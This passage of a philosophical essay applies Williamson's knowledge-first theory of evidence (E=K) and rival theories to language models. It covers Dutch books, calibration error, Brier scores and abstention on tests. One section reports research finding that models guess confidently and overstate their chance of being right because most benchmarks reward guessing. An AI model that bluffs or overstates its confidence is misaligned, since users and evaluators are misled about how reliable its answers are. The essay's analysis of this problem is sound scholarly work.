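A bookmaker could exploit this. The model would pay $30 for a bet that returns $100 if A is true and $40 for a similar bet on B, and it would sell a bet on "A or B" for $30. It would have to pay out anything it won on the first two bets on the third, so it would lose $40 whatever happened. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A person torn between the same three views would average them and answer 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which add up. Goldstein argues that picking the most probable answer differs from averaging.

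This matters for E=K because evidential probabilities always obey the laws of probability. If a model answers 30%, 40% and 30%, at least one of the three must be more than 13 percentage points away from its evidential probability, whatever the model knows. So incoherence is a fault we can detect without knowing the model's evidence.

The argument has two main assumptions. The first is that the model's token probabilities respect the meanings of sentences, so that its answers about A, B and "A or B" all come from the same three views. The second is that the model is unsure which figure to state. The second seems weaker to me, because a network could do the averaging internally and then put nearly all its probability on "21%". Goldstein replies that training discourages such extreme predictions, since claims about likelihood vary in the training data as much as any others. That is a fair point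 about pretraining, but reinforcement learning can reward a model for stating the correct figure no matter how much the original texts varied.

The evidence suggests that "never" is too strong. Shao and colleagues sent every problem in a fresh conversation, so the models couldn't adjust an answer to fit earlier ones. When the prompt grouped the reports by source, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of the exact probability in at least 2,970 of the 2,976 problems. Forecasts are harder than these problems, where the prompt determined the answer. Filbry and colleagues asked three models about related future events, such as a film's ratings, and looked for Dutch books. With separate chats, they found Dutch books more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked within one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma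 4 31B.

Goldstein anticipated the improvement. A model can take its earlier answers into account within one conversation, and he suggests that each conversation may create its own agent, even if the underlying model isn't one. This fits well with E=K, under which the same model can have different evidence in different conversations. But a model can easily become coherent without following its evidence. After answering 30% for A and 40% for B, it only has to answer 70% for "A or B" to be coherent. If its evidence supports 21%, 25% and 46%, all three answers are wrong, even though they are coherent.

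### Judging a model that believed a false page

Suppose the page that gives 1935 is wrong, and the model answers "1935" with a credence of 0.95. Its evidence supports a credence of 0.69 if it knows what is written on the page, and 0.2 if it doesn't know even that. Either way, 0.95 is too high. The model would have done better to answer that one page gives 1935 and that it hasn't checked the date elsewhere.

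The other judgment is about the disposition that produced the answer, and a single answer isn't enough to assess that. We would have to know how the model treats pages of this kind in general, including true ones. This is easier to learn about a model than about a person, because researchers can run the same model again from the same starting point with a different page.

Suppose 95 of a hundred museum pages are right. A model that believes all of them could gain 95 pieces of knowledge and five false beliefs. A second model believes only the 40 pages it can independently confirm. It makes no mistakes, but it remains ignorant about the other 60 museums. Williamson gives no formula for the right balance between the two. The first model seems clearly better for planning a visit, but most people would want the second if the pages gave drug doses.

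The two judgments also call for different repairs. If the model trusted a site that is nearly always right, it makes sense to correct the page, because a more suspicious model would learn much less from the site's other pages. If the model would have believed the same sentence on any site, the developer has to change the model, because correcting the page won't help with the next forgery.

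## Does good calibration show that a model follows its evidence?

To judge a single answer under E=K, we need to know what the model knew when it gave the answer, and researchers can rarely find that out. They can more easily collect thousands of answers, record how confident the model was in each, and count how many were right. This measures calibration, which is how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right. But a model can be well calibrated while neglecting its evidence, and following its evidence doesn't guarantee that it will be well calibrated.

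### Two ways to score confidence

A model is calibrated if the claims it makes at 80% confidence are true 80% of the time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with a weather forecaster. In 1982 the statistician A. P. Dawid required that, for every percentage a forecaster uses, it should rain on about that percentage of the days given that forecast.

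Researchers measure how far a model is from perfect calibration by sorting its claims into groups by confidence. In each group they take the gap between the model's confidence and the share of claims that are true. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model makes 60 claims with confidence 0.8, of which 42 are true, and 40 claims with confidence 0.6, of which 24 are true. In the first group 70% are true, so the gap is 0.1. In the second group 60% are true, so there is no gap. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

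The Brier score looks at each claim separately:

Brier score = average of (c − t)²

Here c is the model's confidence in a claim, and t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better. A claim made with 0.8 confidence adds 0.04 to the total if it is true and 0.64 if it is false.

The gap is squared to reward honesty. If you are 90% confident and report 0.9, your expected score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. If you report 1 or 0.8 instead, your expected score is 0.10, which is worse. A scoring rule is called strictly proper if you always expect a better score from reporting your own probabilities than from reporting any others.

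We can calculate both measures from the model's confidence in each claim and whether the claim is true, without any information about what the model had read or what it knew.

### A hundred claims from one source

Suppose a model retrieves 100 opening dates from a source that is correct about 90% of the time. Of these dates, 90 are true, and the model gives all 100 a confidence of 0.9. Its calibration error is 0 and its Brier score is 0.09.

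Does this model follow its evidence? Assume first that it knows the 90 true dates. Under E=K, each of them has an evidential probability of 1. The ten false dates can't be evidence, but the model knows that the source gives them and that the source is usually right, so each has an evidential probability of about 0.9. (The model must not know that exactly ten of the hundred are false. Together with the 90 dates it knows, that would rule out the other ten.)

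| Confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all 100 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 1 for the 90 true dates, 0.9 for the 10 false ones | 0.09 | 0.081 |
| 1 for all 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

On this assumption, the perfectly calibrated model is underconfident about 90 of the dates. The confidences that fit its evidence, in the second row, have a better Brier score but are badly calibrated, because every date with a confidence of 0.9 is false. So evidential probabilities can be miscalibrated.

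Williamson's *Very Improbable Knowing* (2014) shows that an intuitive principle called reflection fails whenever thinkers can know something without knowing that they know it, or fail to know something without knowing that they fail. According to reflection, if the evidential probability of a claim is 0.9, then given that fact the claim has a 0.9 chance of being true. The example is one such failure, because a date with an evidential probability of 0.9 is certain to be false.

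Assume instead that a source that is wrong one time in ten gives no knowledge even when it is right. Then the model knows only what the source says, so the evidential probability of each date is 0.9. The model's confidence is now exactly right, though its answers and scores are the same as before.

So the verdict depends on what knowledge requires, and we can't determine that from an error rate. Williamson argues in *Probability and Danger* (2009) that a belief's safety depends on whether it could easily have been false, which is different from how likely it is to be false. He thinks that in extreme cases we can even know objectively improbable truths.

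Two sources may have the same error rate but differ in whether a model that learns from them knows the dates they get right. In the first source, a careless typist gets one date in ten wrong at random. Any of the correct dates could easily have been mistyped, so the model probably doesn't know them. The second source copies its dates from museum records, but a fire destroyed a tenth of the records, and the editors guessed those dates without saying so. A date copied from a surviving record could hardly have been wrong, so the model may well know it. A philosopher with a stricter standard for knowledge would object that the model could just as easily have looked up a museum whose records had burned. The calibration error is 0 for both sources, whichever standard is right.

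### Calibration without attention to the evidence

A model can also be perfectly calibrated while ignoring evidence that it has under any theory of evidence. Suppose that 50 of the hundred dates come from museums' own websites and are all true, while the other 50 come from travel blogs and 40 of them are true. One model assigns every date a probability of 0.9. Another assigns 1 to the museum dates and 0.8 to the blog dates. Both have a calibration error of 0. If both models know where each date came from and how reliable each kind of source is, the first has ignored something it knows.

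The two models do differ in Brier score, which is 0.09 for the first and 0.08 for the second. But a researcher who tested only the first model would see a calibration error of 0 and a fairly good Brier score, and could not tell from either number that a better answer was available.

A model can be well calibrated without following its evidence. Kalai and colleagues use their own calibration measure for the probabilities that a model gives to whole texts, and they point out that a model with no knowledge of a language can score perfectly on it by giving every possible text the same probability. Keeling and Street quote earlier researchers' warning that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person. Its percentages would be useful, but they might not reflect the model's own confidence.

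A model can also respond perfectly to its evidence and still get terrible scores. Suppose a forger writes convincing histories for a hundred museums, all with wrong dates. A model that knows what the pages say, and knows that pages of this kind are right nine times in ten, should have about 0.9 confidence in each date. Its calibration error would be about 0.9 and its Brier score about 0.81. Test designers can produce a milder version of this problem by keeping only the questions that earlier models got wrong. If reliable-looking sources often get the answers to these questions wrong, poor scores partly result from how the designers chose the questions.

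### Does probability 1 license recklessness?

Under E=K, everything a model knows has an evidential probability of 1, which can seem to justify reckless bets. Suppose a model knows that a museum opened in 1935, and someone offers a bet that pays one dollar if it did and costs a million dollars if it didn't. Since the probability is 1, the expected gain is one dollar, so the model should apparently recommend the bet. Hardly anyone would want that advice, even from a model that was right about the date.

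Williamson replies in *Knowledge and Its Limits* that an evidential probability measures how strongly a thinker's knowledge supports a hypothesis, not the odds at which the thinker should bet on it. Other theories need a similar distinction. The usual laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, including theorems with proofs hundreds of pages long, but it would be unwise to stake your life on such a theorem just because you had checked the proof yourself.

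He also says that a proposition loses its probability of 1 when the thinker stops knowing it. The offer of the bet could make a model stop knowing the date, if the model recognizes that somebody who risks a million dollars to win one presumably has a reason to think the date is wrong.

Williamson's reply creates a problem for anyone who wants to use E=K to judge models, because doing so assumes that a good thinker's credences match its evidential probabilities. If credence should be understood in terms of betting, as many philosophers think, the reply undermines this assumption. A model with a credence of 0.99 in a date it knows would refuse the million-dollar bet, and we couldn't say it was making a mistake.

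A defender of E=K could instead understand credence as strength of conviction. A credence of 0.99 in something the model knows is then slightly too low, but the error is trivial compared with that of a credence of 0.6.

The objection is stronger as a point about what a model should tell its users. A user who reads "100%" can't check whether the model knows the date or has repeated one of the source's errors. Knowing that the model is right about such things nine times in ten helps the user decide how much to risk. So a model could reasonably say 90% to a user even if the probability on its own evidence was 1.

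### Not knowing what one's evidence is

In the example of the hundred dates, the model can't tell which dates it knows. Williamson thinks people are often in the same position, like the zoo visitor who mistook a painted mule for a zebra. Philosophers call it a failure of negative introspection when someone lacks a piece of evidence and can't know that they lack it.

Even without being deceived, an animal can fail to know that its evidence lacks some proposition. Williamson imagines an animal whose senses constantly supply it with knowledge. To find out that its evidence lacks a proposition, it would have to search everything it knows and notice that the proposition isn't there. It might wait for a signal from memory and give up after five minutes. During those five minutes its evidence doesn't include the proposition, but for all the animal knows, the signal may still come.

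Models with partial knowledge of a subject face a similar task. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can simply say it doesn't know the answer, but one that knows some has to work out how confident to be.

Positive introspection would mean that whenever something is part of your evidence, you can know that it is. Williamson uses a clock to argue that this fails too, and can fail badly. In the example, you look from some distance at an unmarked clock face with one hand, which can point to any of 60 positions. Your eyesight lets you know the hand's position to within two steps, so if it is at 20, you know that it is somewhere from 18 to 22.

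You don't know that you know this, because for all you know the hand is at 21. If it were, you would know only that it was between 19 and 23, so you wouldn't know that it was between 18 and 22. You wouldn't know this if the hand were at 18, 19 or 22 either. Your evidence leaves the five positions from 18 to 22 open, and you know that the hand is between 18 and 22 only if it is at 20. If all positions are equally probable at first, the evidential probability that you know this is 1/5. But you do know that the hand is between 18 and 22, so the evidential probability that it is in that range is 1.

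In general, if your eyesight is accurate to within h steps, the probability that you know is

1 / (2h + 1)

If we divide the same clock face into 600 positions and your eyesight stays the same, h is 20 and the probability falls to 1/41, or about 0.02. So you can know something even when your own evidence makes it almost certain that you don't know it.

Raising Williamson's standard for knowledge would not avoid this result, because a higher standard means a wider margin h, which makes the probability lower still. The argument also doesn't depend on E=K, since a similar formula applies if evidence is something other than knowledge but still leaves a margin around the hand's true position. The simple clock assumes that the margin is the same everywhere. Williamson also considers margins that vary. The probability that you know can then be higher, but it is still at most about a half if the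 margin is as likely to be smaller than its actual value as larger.

This is a problem for Borges's rule that it is reasonable to believe something if and only if, on your evidence, you very probably know it. By that rule, it wouldn't be reasonable to believe that the hand is between 18 and 22, even though you know it is. A rule that requires only high evidential probability is too permissive instead. On the 600-position clock, there is a 40/41 probability that the hand is in the range you know it to be in and that you don't know it is. So by this rule it would be reasonable to believe "The hand is in this range, and I don't know that it is", which sounds absurd.

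Models are often instructed to answer only if they know. Williamson describes a version of Hamlet for whom it is rational to act if and only if he knows a certain truth. Hamlet does know it, but it is almost certain on his evidence that he doesn't. Williamson concludes that it is rational for Hamlet to act, and that if he doesn't, he has a good excuse but not a justification. By the same reasoning, a model that knows a date but declines to give it because, on its evidence, it probably doesn't know has broken the instruction, though it has an excuse.

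### Training towards a standard the model can't detect

Williamson also describes a clock whose hand can appear to be somewhere it isn't. Suppose it always appears to be at 20, and you always believe that it is between 18 and 22. In his model, the further the hand's apparent position is from its real one, the less you know.

| Where the hand really is | What you know | Evidential probability that it is between 18 and 22 |
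|---|---|---|
| 20 | It is between 18 and 22 | 1 |
| 21 | It is between 17 and 23 | 5/7, about 0.71 |
| 24 | It is between 14 and 26 | 5/13, about 0.38 |

When the hand is at 21, your belief is true but isn't knowledge, as in a Gettier case. Everything looks the same to you in all three rows, but the right credence differs between them.

A model with two museum pages that are identical token for token is in the same situation. It has to give both the same credence, even if E=K sets 1 for the page that gives it knowledge and 0.9 for the other. Training can't change this. Suppose a developer trains the model on the Brier score, and nothing in the text distinguishes the 90 true dates from the ten false ones. The model has to choose one confidence c for all of them, and its average score is

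0.9 × (1 − c)² + 0.1 × c²

This is lowest when c is 0.9. So the training teaches the model how often the claims are true, and the model cannot achieve the score of 0.081 in the earlier table.

The result is worse if the developer finds out which dates the model knows and trains it to match E=K. The target would be 1 for the 90 dates the model knows and 0.9 for the other ten, and squared-error training would settle on the average, 0.99. The model would report 99% confidence in a source that is right 90% of the time, and its Brier score would rise to about 0.098. So E=K is a poor training target when the model can't tell the two kinds of case apart, even if it is the correct theory of evidence.

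A related puzzle arises in the theory of updating. Schoenfield (2017) proves in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy* that the most accurate way to respond to learning P is to conditionalise on the proposition that you have learned P, rather than on P itself. Suppose you look at the clock with 60 positions and learn that the hand is between 18 and 22. You learn exactly this only when the hand is at 20, so Schoenfield's rule would make you certain that it is at 20, even though your eyesight isn't precise enough to show this.

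In *Evidential externalism and evidence of irrationality*, Wolfgang Schwarz argues that a thinker in this position can't reliably match her beliefs to her evidence. Her beliefs depend on how things look to her, but her evidence can differ even when things look the same. He thinks it doesn't help to tell her to follow a rule that she can't reliably follow. In *Updating for Externalists*, Dmitri Gallow responds to the same difficulty by looking for the most accurate rule among those available to her.

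Schwarz admits that his argument isn't conclusive for people, because a person's beliefs might track her evidence perfectly without her knowing what she believes. A model's beliefs can't track its evidence this way in the case of the two identical museum pages, since its credence has to be the same for both.

A defender of E=K can answer that we can't always tell whether an answer is true either, yet we still call a false answer wrong. We can likewise use E=K to assess a credence afterwards, when we know more than the model did. For training, accuracy is the sensible target. If the model can tell museum sites from travel blogs, Brier training will reward it for saying 1 for the museum sites and 0.8 for the blogs instead of 0.9 for both, which brings its confidence closer to what its knowledge of its sources supports.

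### What models' confidence in their own answers shows

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, so all three answers are false and the model cannot have known any of them. Since the answers also contradict one another, the model apparently had no settled belief about the date.

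They also asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", again telling the model to answer only if it knew. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, when the right answer is 1. Here the model could have worked out the answer. If it knew how the word is spelled, its evidence settled the question, and its answers went against that evidence. The model processes the word as a few chunks of several letters, which may explain the error. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and got the right answer.

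The birthday errors have a more general cause, which Kalai and colleagues trace to pretraining. They prove that, apart from small corrections,

error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudging whether a text is valid) − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration by comparing how often genuine texts and the model's own texts get a probability above a certain threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the model gave systematically too much or too little probability to the texts above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions. So a well-calibrated model that has only been pretrained must produce some falsehoods about facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect such a model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

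Conversely, a model that never makes errors must be miscalibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never says anything false, but it predicts text badly because people's texts are full of answers that aren't in its database.

This result is about frequency and doesn't show that a calibrated model goes against its evidence. When a model has no information about someone's birthday, its evidence supports spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates. If it then picks one of those dates at random and states it as a fact, its credences still follow its evidence, but its statement doesn't.

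Later training could stop a model from doing this, but developers often reward it instead. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine marked every answer right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and it reports that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues also reprint results showing that GPT-4, an early model, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

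OpenAI's post compares two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly, but when gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini −51.

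Some of the models' right answers may have been knowledge, though others were probably lucky guesses, and the wrong answers weren't knowledge. The 52% of questions that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined are the hardest to interpret, because a model may know an answer without being able to tell that it does. Some of these cases may resemble Radford's examinee, who knows his history and thinks he is guessing. Gekhman and colleagues' probes sometimes ranked the right answer first when the model never gave it, which also suggests that a model may know answers it doesn't give. So the rise in abstentions probably removed many bad guesses but may also have withheld some knowledge, and the percentages don't show how much of each.

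To discourage guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in each test question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises a model's expected score only if its probability of being right is greater than t.

Applying this test to the hundred dates shows how much can depend on the theory of knowledge. With a target of 0.95, a wrong answer loses 19 points. A model that says 0.9 for everything should decline all hundred questions and score 0, because answering them all would score 90 − 190 = −100. If the model knows the 90 true dates, a thinker who followed the evidence exactly would give those, decline the other ten, and score 90. But a model that can't distinguish the two groups can score at best 0. A grader would be right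 to prefer its silence to a hundred answers, although under E=K it would be withholding 90 things it knows.

Kalai and colleagues suggest testing a model's "behavioural calibration" by comparing its accuracy and errors at several confidence targets. This test would be harder to pass by imitation than a request for a percentage, because the model has to change what it does. It also wouldn't rely on stated percentages, which Wang and colleagues found were high for both right and wrong answers. But it would measure only how often a model is right when it chooses to answer.

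Researchers can compare confidence with evidence more directly when the prompt determines the correct probability, as in Shao and colleagues' 2026 problems about sources that share their errors. A model that had learned only how often its answers are right would fail on these problems, because the correct probability changes each time. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities. This is good reason to think they can follow evidence given in a prompt, though the test didn't require finding out what they already knew.

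## What do other theories of evidence say about the same model?

Under E=K, a model's evidence depends on facts that nobody can find by inspecting its weights or its context window. Other philosophers define evidence differently, and some of their definitions look easier to apply. The museum page is a good test. In the good case, the page correctly says that the museum opened in 1935. In the bad case, the page is identical, but the museum opened in, say, 1938. As before, 1935 has an initial probability of 0.2, which should rise to 0.69 given that such a page gives that year.

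The philosophers discussed here developed their theories for people, so this section derives what each theory implies about the model. To compare the theories fairly, it assumes that models have whatever mental states or knowledge each theory requires.

### Present mental states

In *Some Virtues of Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (2005) hold that evidence consists only of mental states and that a belief is justified if and only if it fits the believer's evidence. The clearest examples of such evidence are the believer's current experiences, such as seeing a tree or recalling a conversation. Feldman and Conee count it as a virtue of their view that victims of massive deception can have mostly justified beliefs. According to *Evidentialism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they think two people in the same internal mental states can't differ in what they are justified in believing.

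A model's closest equivalent to a present mental state is probably its internal activity while it processes the context window. The same weights and tokens produce the same activity, so that activity is identical in the two museum cases. In both, the model seems to read that the museum opened in 1935, and a credence of 0.69 fits that evidence if the model also draws on what it has learned about such pages. Feldman and Conee hold that even a modest balance of support justifies belief, so by their standard the model may believe the date in both cases. They require support beyond reasonable doubt for knowledge, and support that warrants a credence of only 0.69 falls short of that.

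This makes grading simpler, but the model's activity may not be the right kind of state. Kerr and Gelfert (2014), in *The 'Extendedness' of Scientific Evidence*, quote a later paper in which Conee and Feldman say that "all ultimate evidence is experiential". Beliefs can be evidence too, but only if something else supports them. A model that had beliefs and no experiences would therefore have no evidence in either museum case, however carefully it read. Dropping the requirement of experience and accepting any internal state that registers the text would produce a different theory.

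Feldman and Conee also admit that they can't say exactly which stored memories count as evidence. *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession* (Perrine 2018) discusses a strict answer from Feldman, that people's evidence includes only what they are currently thinking about. Perrine objects that he knows he is a brother even in a dreamless sleep. On the strict answer, nothing stored in a model's weights would be evidence until a prompt brought it out.

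Kevin McCain's more generous answer also counts whatever a person is disposed to bring to mind when reflecting on the question. On this view, switching on a model's reasoning could give it more evidence, since reasoning helps models recall stored facts. But Perrine describes Ray, a racist expert on child development who has done sound studies and can summarise them on request. When Ray reflects on why their conclusion is true, he thinks only of his prejudices. McCain's view therefore excludes the studies from Ray's evidence for that conclusion, which seems wrong. Similarly, a model might be able to state when asked that the museum celebrated its fiftieth anniversary in 1988, yet fail to recall this when a user asks for the opening year.

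### Whatever one is certain of

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a prominent version of Bayesianism on which a person's evidence is, in effect, whatever she is psychologically certain of. Subjective Bayesians let people start from almost any consistent probabilities. The encyclopedia's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* divides updating into two steps. First the probability of some statement rises to 1 without any inference, and then the person conditionalises on it. Conditionalising does not correct a mistake made in the first step.

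If the model becomes certain only that the page gives 1935, its credence in the date should be 0.69 in both cases. If it becomes certain that the museum opened in 1935, the date is evidence in both cases, even the one where it is false and rules out the true date. Conditionalising can't lower a probability of 1, so the model should go on answering 1935 even if it later reads a correction from the museum.

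Timothy Williamson objects to all subjective theories of this kind, including the view that evidence consists of mental states, because a Holocaust denier may do very well by their standards if he is consistent and blinkered enough. The same is true of a model whose training has made it sure that bakers bake cakes at 450°F.

It is hard to find anyone who defends the certainty view outright. Jon Williamson (not Timothy Williamson), who also rejects E=K, suspects in *Deliberation, Judgement and the Nature of Evidence* (2015) that it is a straw man. Bayesians say that people should be certain of their evidence, but it doesn't follow that everything they are certain of is evidence. If it were, a football fan who was certain that Forest Green Rovers would win their next match would be rationally required to be certain of it. Jon Williamson proposes that evidence is whatever a person rationally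 takes for granted. On that view, the date could be evidence in both museum cases, as long as it was reasonable to rely on the page.

A standard language model gives every possible next token some probability, however small, so the assent formula never returns a credence of exactly 1. Read strictly, the theory implies that the model has no evidence. A developer could count any credence above 0.99 as certainty, but the small risks of error would add up over many claims.

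Richard Jeffrey, himself a Bayesian, rejected the assumption that learning requires certainty. In Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, you are about to hear a recording of a Shakespeare reading, and you know that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. You think both equally likely, but once you hear the voice you are 90% sure that it is Gielgud's. You can't describe what you heard in any sentence that you are certain of and that would justify the change. Jeffrey's rule starts from the new probabilities and averages. For a hypothesis H, with O for Olivier and G for Gielgud:

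new P(H) = new P(O) × old P(H | O) + new P(G) × old P(H | G)

Suppose the museum page is a blurred scan, and the model is 80% sure it reads 1935 and 20% sure it reads 1953. The probability of 1935 is 0.69 if the page reads 1935 and about 0.08 if it reads 1953. The model's credence in 1935 should then be 0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.08, or about 0.57.

The rule depends on the 80% figure and can't be used to judge whether that figure is reasonable. Jon Williamson illustrates this with a colour-blind person who sees a jacket as green and is 99% sure that it is green. If only credences that come directly from observation count as evidence, and she learned of her colour blindness from someone else, she has no evidence against her first impression. A model that learned from its developers that it often misreads digits in scans would be in the same position.

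### Facts within reach

Simion defines evidence as facts that bring a thinker closer to knowledge. In *Evidence as Knowledge Indicators*, a fact e is evidence for p if and only if the thinker is in a position to know e and

P(p | e) > P(p)

where P is the probability on the thinker's total evidence. If e were already part of that total, its probability would be 1, and conditionalising on it would change nothing. So the definition works only if P is the probability on the rest of her evidence.

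Someone can be in a position to know a fact without knowing or believing it. For Simion, this depends on whether a thinker of that kind could easily take the fact in. It has to be the right sort of information for that thinker and close at hand, and there mustn't be too much to take in at once. Your car in the driveway is evidence to Simion that you are home, but not to her three-year-old son, who can't make the connection. People ought to read the newspaper on the table in front of them, but they needn't read a letter under the doormat. If you would have to go into the next room to learn something, you are only in a position to *come* to know it.

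In the good museum case, both the date and the fact that the page gives it are evidence. In the bad case, only the fact that the page gives the date is evidence, but it counts even if the model goes straight to "1935" without ever thinking that the page gives that year. Simion therefore avoids Kelly's problem about deceived people who never think about appearances. Her own example is a brain recently put in a vat, which has evidence that there is a tree in front of it because it is in a position to know that it is having an experience as of a tree.

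Simion's theory differs most from E=K when the model overlooks the sentence. Under E=K, the sentence then isn't evidence, and a credence of 0.2 is correct. Under Simion's theory, the sentence is within reach, and the credence should have risen. She describes a detective who hears that John is a butler, that John is a very nice man with an impeccable record, and that a witness saw the only butler fitting that description stab the victim. Wishful thinking keeps the detective from believing the last fact, so he concludes that John is innocent. Simion thinks he had the evidence and resisted it. A page that the search tool never retrieved is more like the table in the next room, so a model that doesn't search makes a different mistake from one that ignores its context window.

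Timothy Williamson worried, in conversation with Simion, that too many facts might be equally available. She answers that in vision, for example, we can rank facts by how central, bright and clear they are. Such a ranking is harder to apply to a context window, because tokens have no brightness and a network can usually draw on any of them directly. A window of a million tokens may contain far more equally available facts than the model can use, and her theory would not settle which of them are evidence.

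The other difficulty is deciding what kind of thinker a model is. Simion concedes that this is a mild problem for her theory even with people. She counts a person's brain architecture as part of her kind and dismisses her biases as mere "furniture", so a biased person can't excuse herself by saying she was unable to believe a witness. A model's weights contain both its ability to read and its biases. If the kind is the network's design, it includes untrained networks that can't read. If it is this exact set of weights, a model that always ignores footnotes can't take them in, so nothing in a footnote is evidence for it. The most workable standard is probably what other models of similar size and training can do.

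### Communities and instruments

In *Evidence and Inference*, Alexander Bird argues for E=K from the role of evidence in extending our knowledge, and his account gives the same result for the museum. In the good case, the model can infer from the date that the museum was open when the Second World War began, and so come to know it. In the bad case, it can draw the same inference, and the conclusion is still true because 1938 is also before the war, but the model doesn't know it because the inference rests on a false date.

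Bird adds that the same reasoning can be faultless or faulty depending on conditions outside the reasoner. An electrician can learn from an ammeter that a battery isn't dead, but only if the ammeter works. So a developer would have to examine the page and the search tool as well as the model.

Bird's book *Knowing Science* (2022) extends the theory from individuals to communities. According to Ross's review, Bird thinks evidence in modern science seldom includes reports of anyone's sense perceptions, because scientists rely on instruments, automated analysis and a division of labour among specialists. Jhun's review (2025) mentions Bird's example of meteorology, where machines collect and process much of the data. On this view, a model's inability to perceive is no reason to deny that it has evidence. Kerr and Gelfert argue that it doesn't matter whether people or machines gather and filter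 evidence, and that some evidence can be gathered only by a larger system of people and devices.

If a community can have evidence, the museum cases involve both the community's evidence and the model's. In the bad case, the museum's staff and historians may know that it opened in 1938 while the model is reading that it opened in 1935. The model's answer then conflicts with their evidence, even if it is a reasonable response to the model's own. A user who wants the right date cares about the community's evidence, but a developer who wants to know how well the model reads has to look at the model's evidence.

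Bird also thinks that a group can know something that none of its members knows. *Are philosophers functionally integrated enough to socially know?* gives his main example, the community of semiconductor physicists, which he considers integrated enough to have such knowledge. Suppose one AI agent learns that the museum received its charter in 1932, and another learns that it opened three years after its charter. If they write this in a shared file that the whole team relies on, Bird might say that the team knows the museum opened in 1935 before any agent has worked it out. Jhun mentions that Bird also uses the story of the emperor's new clothes, in which everyone knows the truth but the society doesn't. Similarly, if every agent notices that a page looks forged but none of them records it, the team doesn't know.

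Critics find it hard to accept that a group can know what no member knows, though *Knowing Science*, by Alexander Bird, offers counterarguments. In the charter example, it seems more natural to say that the team could easily have found out the date than that it knew the date. Either way, we can criticise a team that never puts the two facts together.

Jon Williamson argues that groups should merge their members' evidence rather than their credences, because the same credence can rest on a lot of evidence or a little. Suppose two agents each report a credence of 0.69 that the year is 1935. The average is 0.69 whether they read the same page or independent ones, but if the pages were independent, the group's credence should be 0.95.

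Jon Williamson and Bird disagree about whether false data can be evidence. Both use the example of meta-analysis, in which researchers pool the results of many studies. Bird counts the outcome as evidence. Jon Williamson says that the pooled data are evidence too, although some of them are false, and that the purpose of pooling is to reduce the effect of the errors. Someone on Bird's side could say that the evidence is only that each study reported its data. Jon Williamson answers that such reports support a conclusion only if we assume that the studies are reliable, which is what is in doubt. This objection seems less serious for a model that has read ten pages about the museum, because how far the pages agree gives some indication of how reliable they are.

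### What is at stake

Weatherson (2024) argues that a person's evidence depends partly on her interests. In one example, Parveen notices her friend Rahul across a restaurant. We would ordinarily say that her evidence includes his presence. She then plays a game in which she can win $50 by picking a true sentence, either "Two plus two equals four" or "Rahul is in this restaurant". The only rational choice is the arithmetic sentence. But if Rahul's presence were part of her evidence, it would have a probability of 1, and the two sentences would be equally good choices. Weatherson concludes that the game removes his presence from her evidence.

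Weatherson imagines an interpreter who assigns evidence to people so that their choices come out as rational. Suppose someone offers a bet on 1935 that wins 1 point or loses 100, and the rest of the thinker's evidence makes the date 90% probable. If the date is part of the evidence, the bet is worth 1 point. If it isn't, the bet is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 points. In simple cases, Weatherson's theory amounts to averaging the two values, which gives −4.05. Declining is worth 0, so the thinker should decline, and the date isn't part of the evidence. By the same calculation, the date can remain evidence if the possible loss is at most 19 points.

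Weatherson thinks a large possible loss is enough to undermine knowledge of the date, whereas Timothy Williamson thinks a strange bet undermines it by suggesting that the date is wrong. Weatherson's condition applies to *knowing* the date, so in the bad case the false date is presumably excluded from the evidence whatever the stakes.

Weatherson calls the averaging formula "barely better than arbitrary" on its own. He defends it with a result from game theory about players who are unsure of the payoffs, and he now rejects his earlier view that the result also holds for players who know the payoffs exactly. He can still use the result because people don't know exactly what their evidence is, and models presumably don't either.

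For a language model, it is also unclear whose interests count. The model may have none. If the user's interests count, the same page can make the date part of the model's evidence when one user asks out of curiosity, but not when another is about to have it carved on a plaque. The model may be unable to tell which kind of user is asking.

### Where the choice of theory changes the grade

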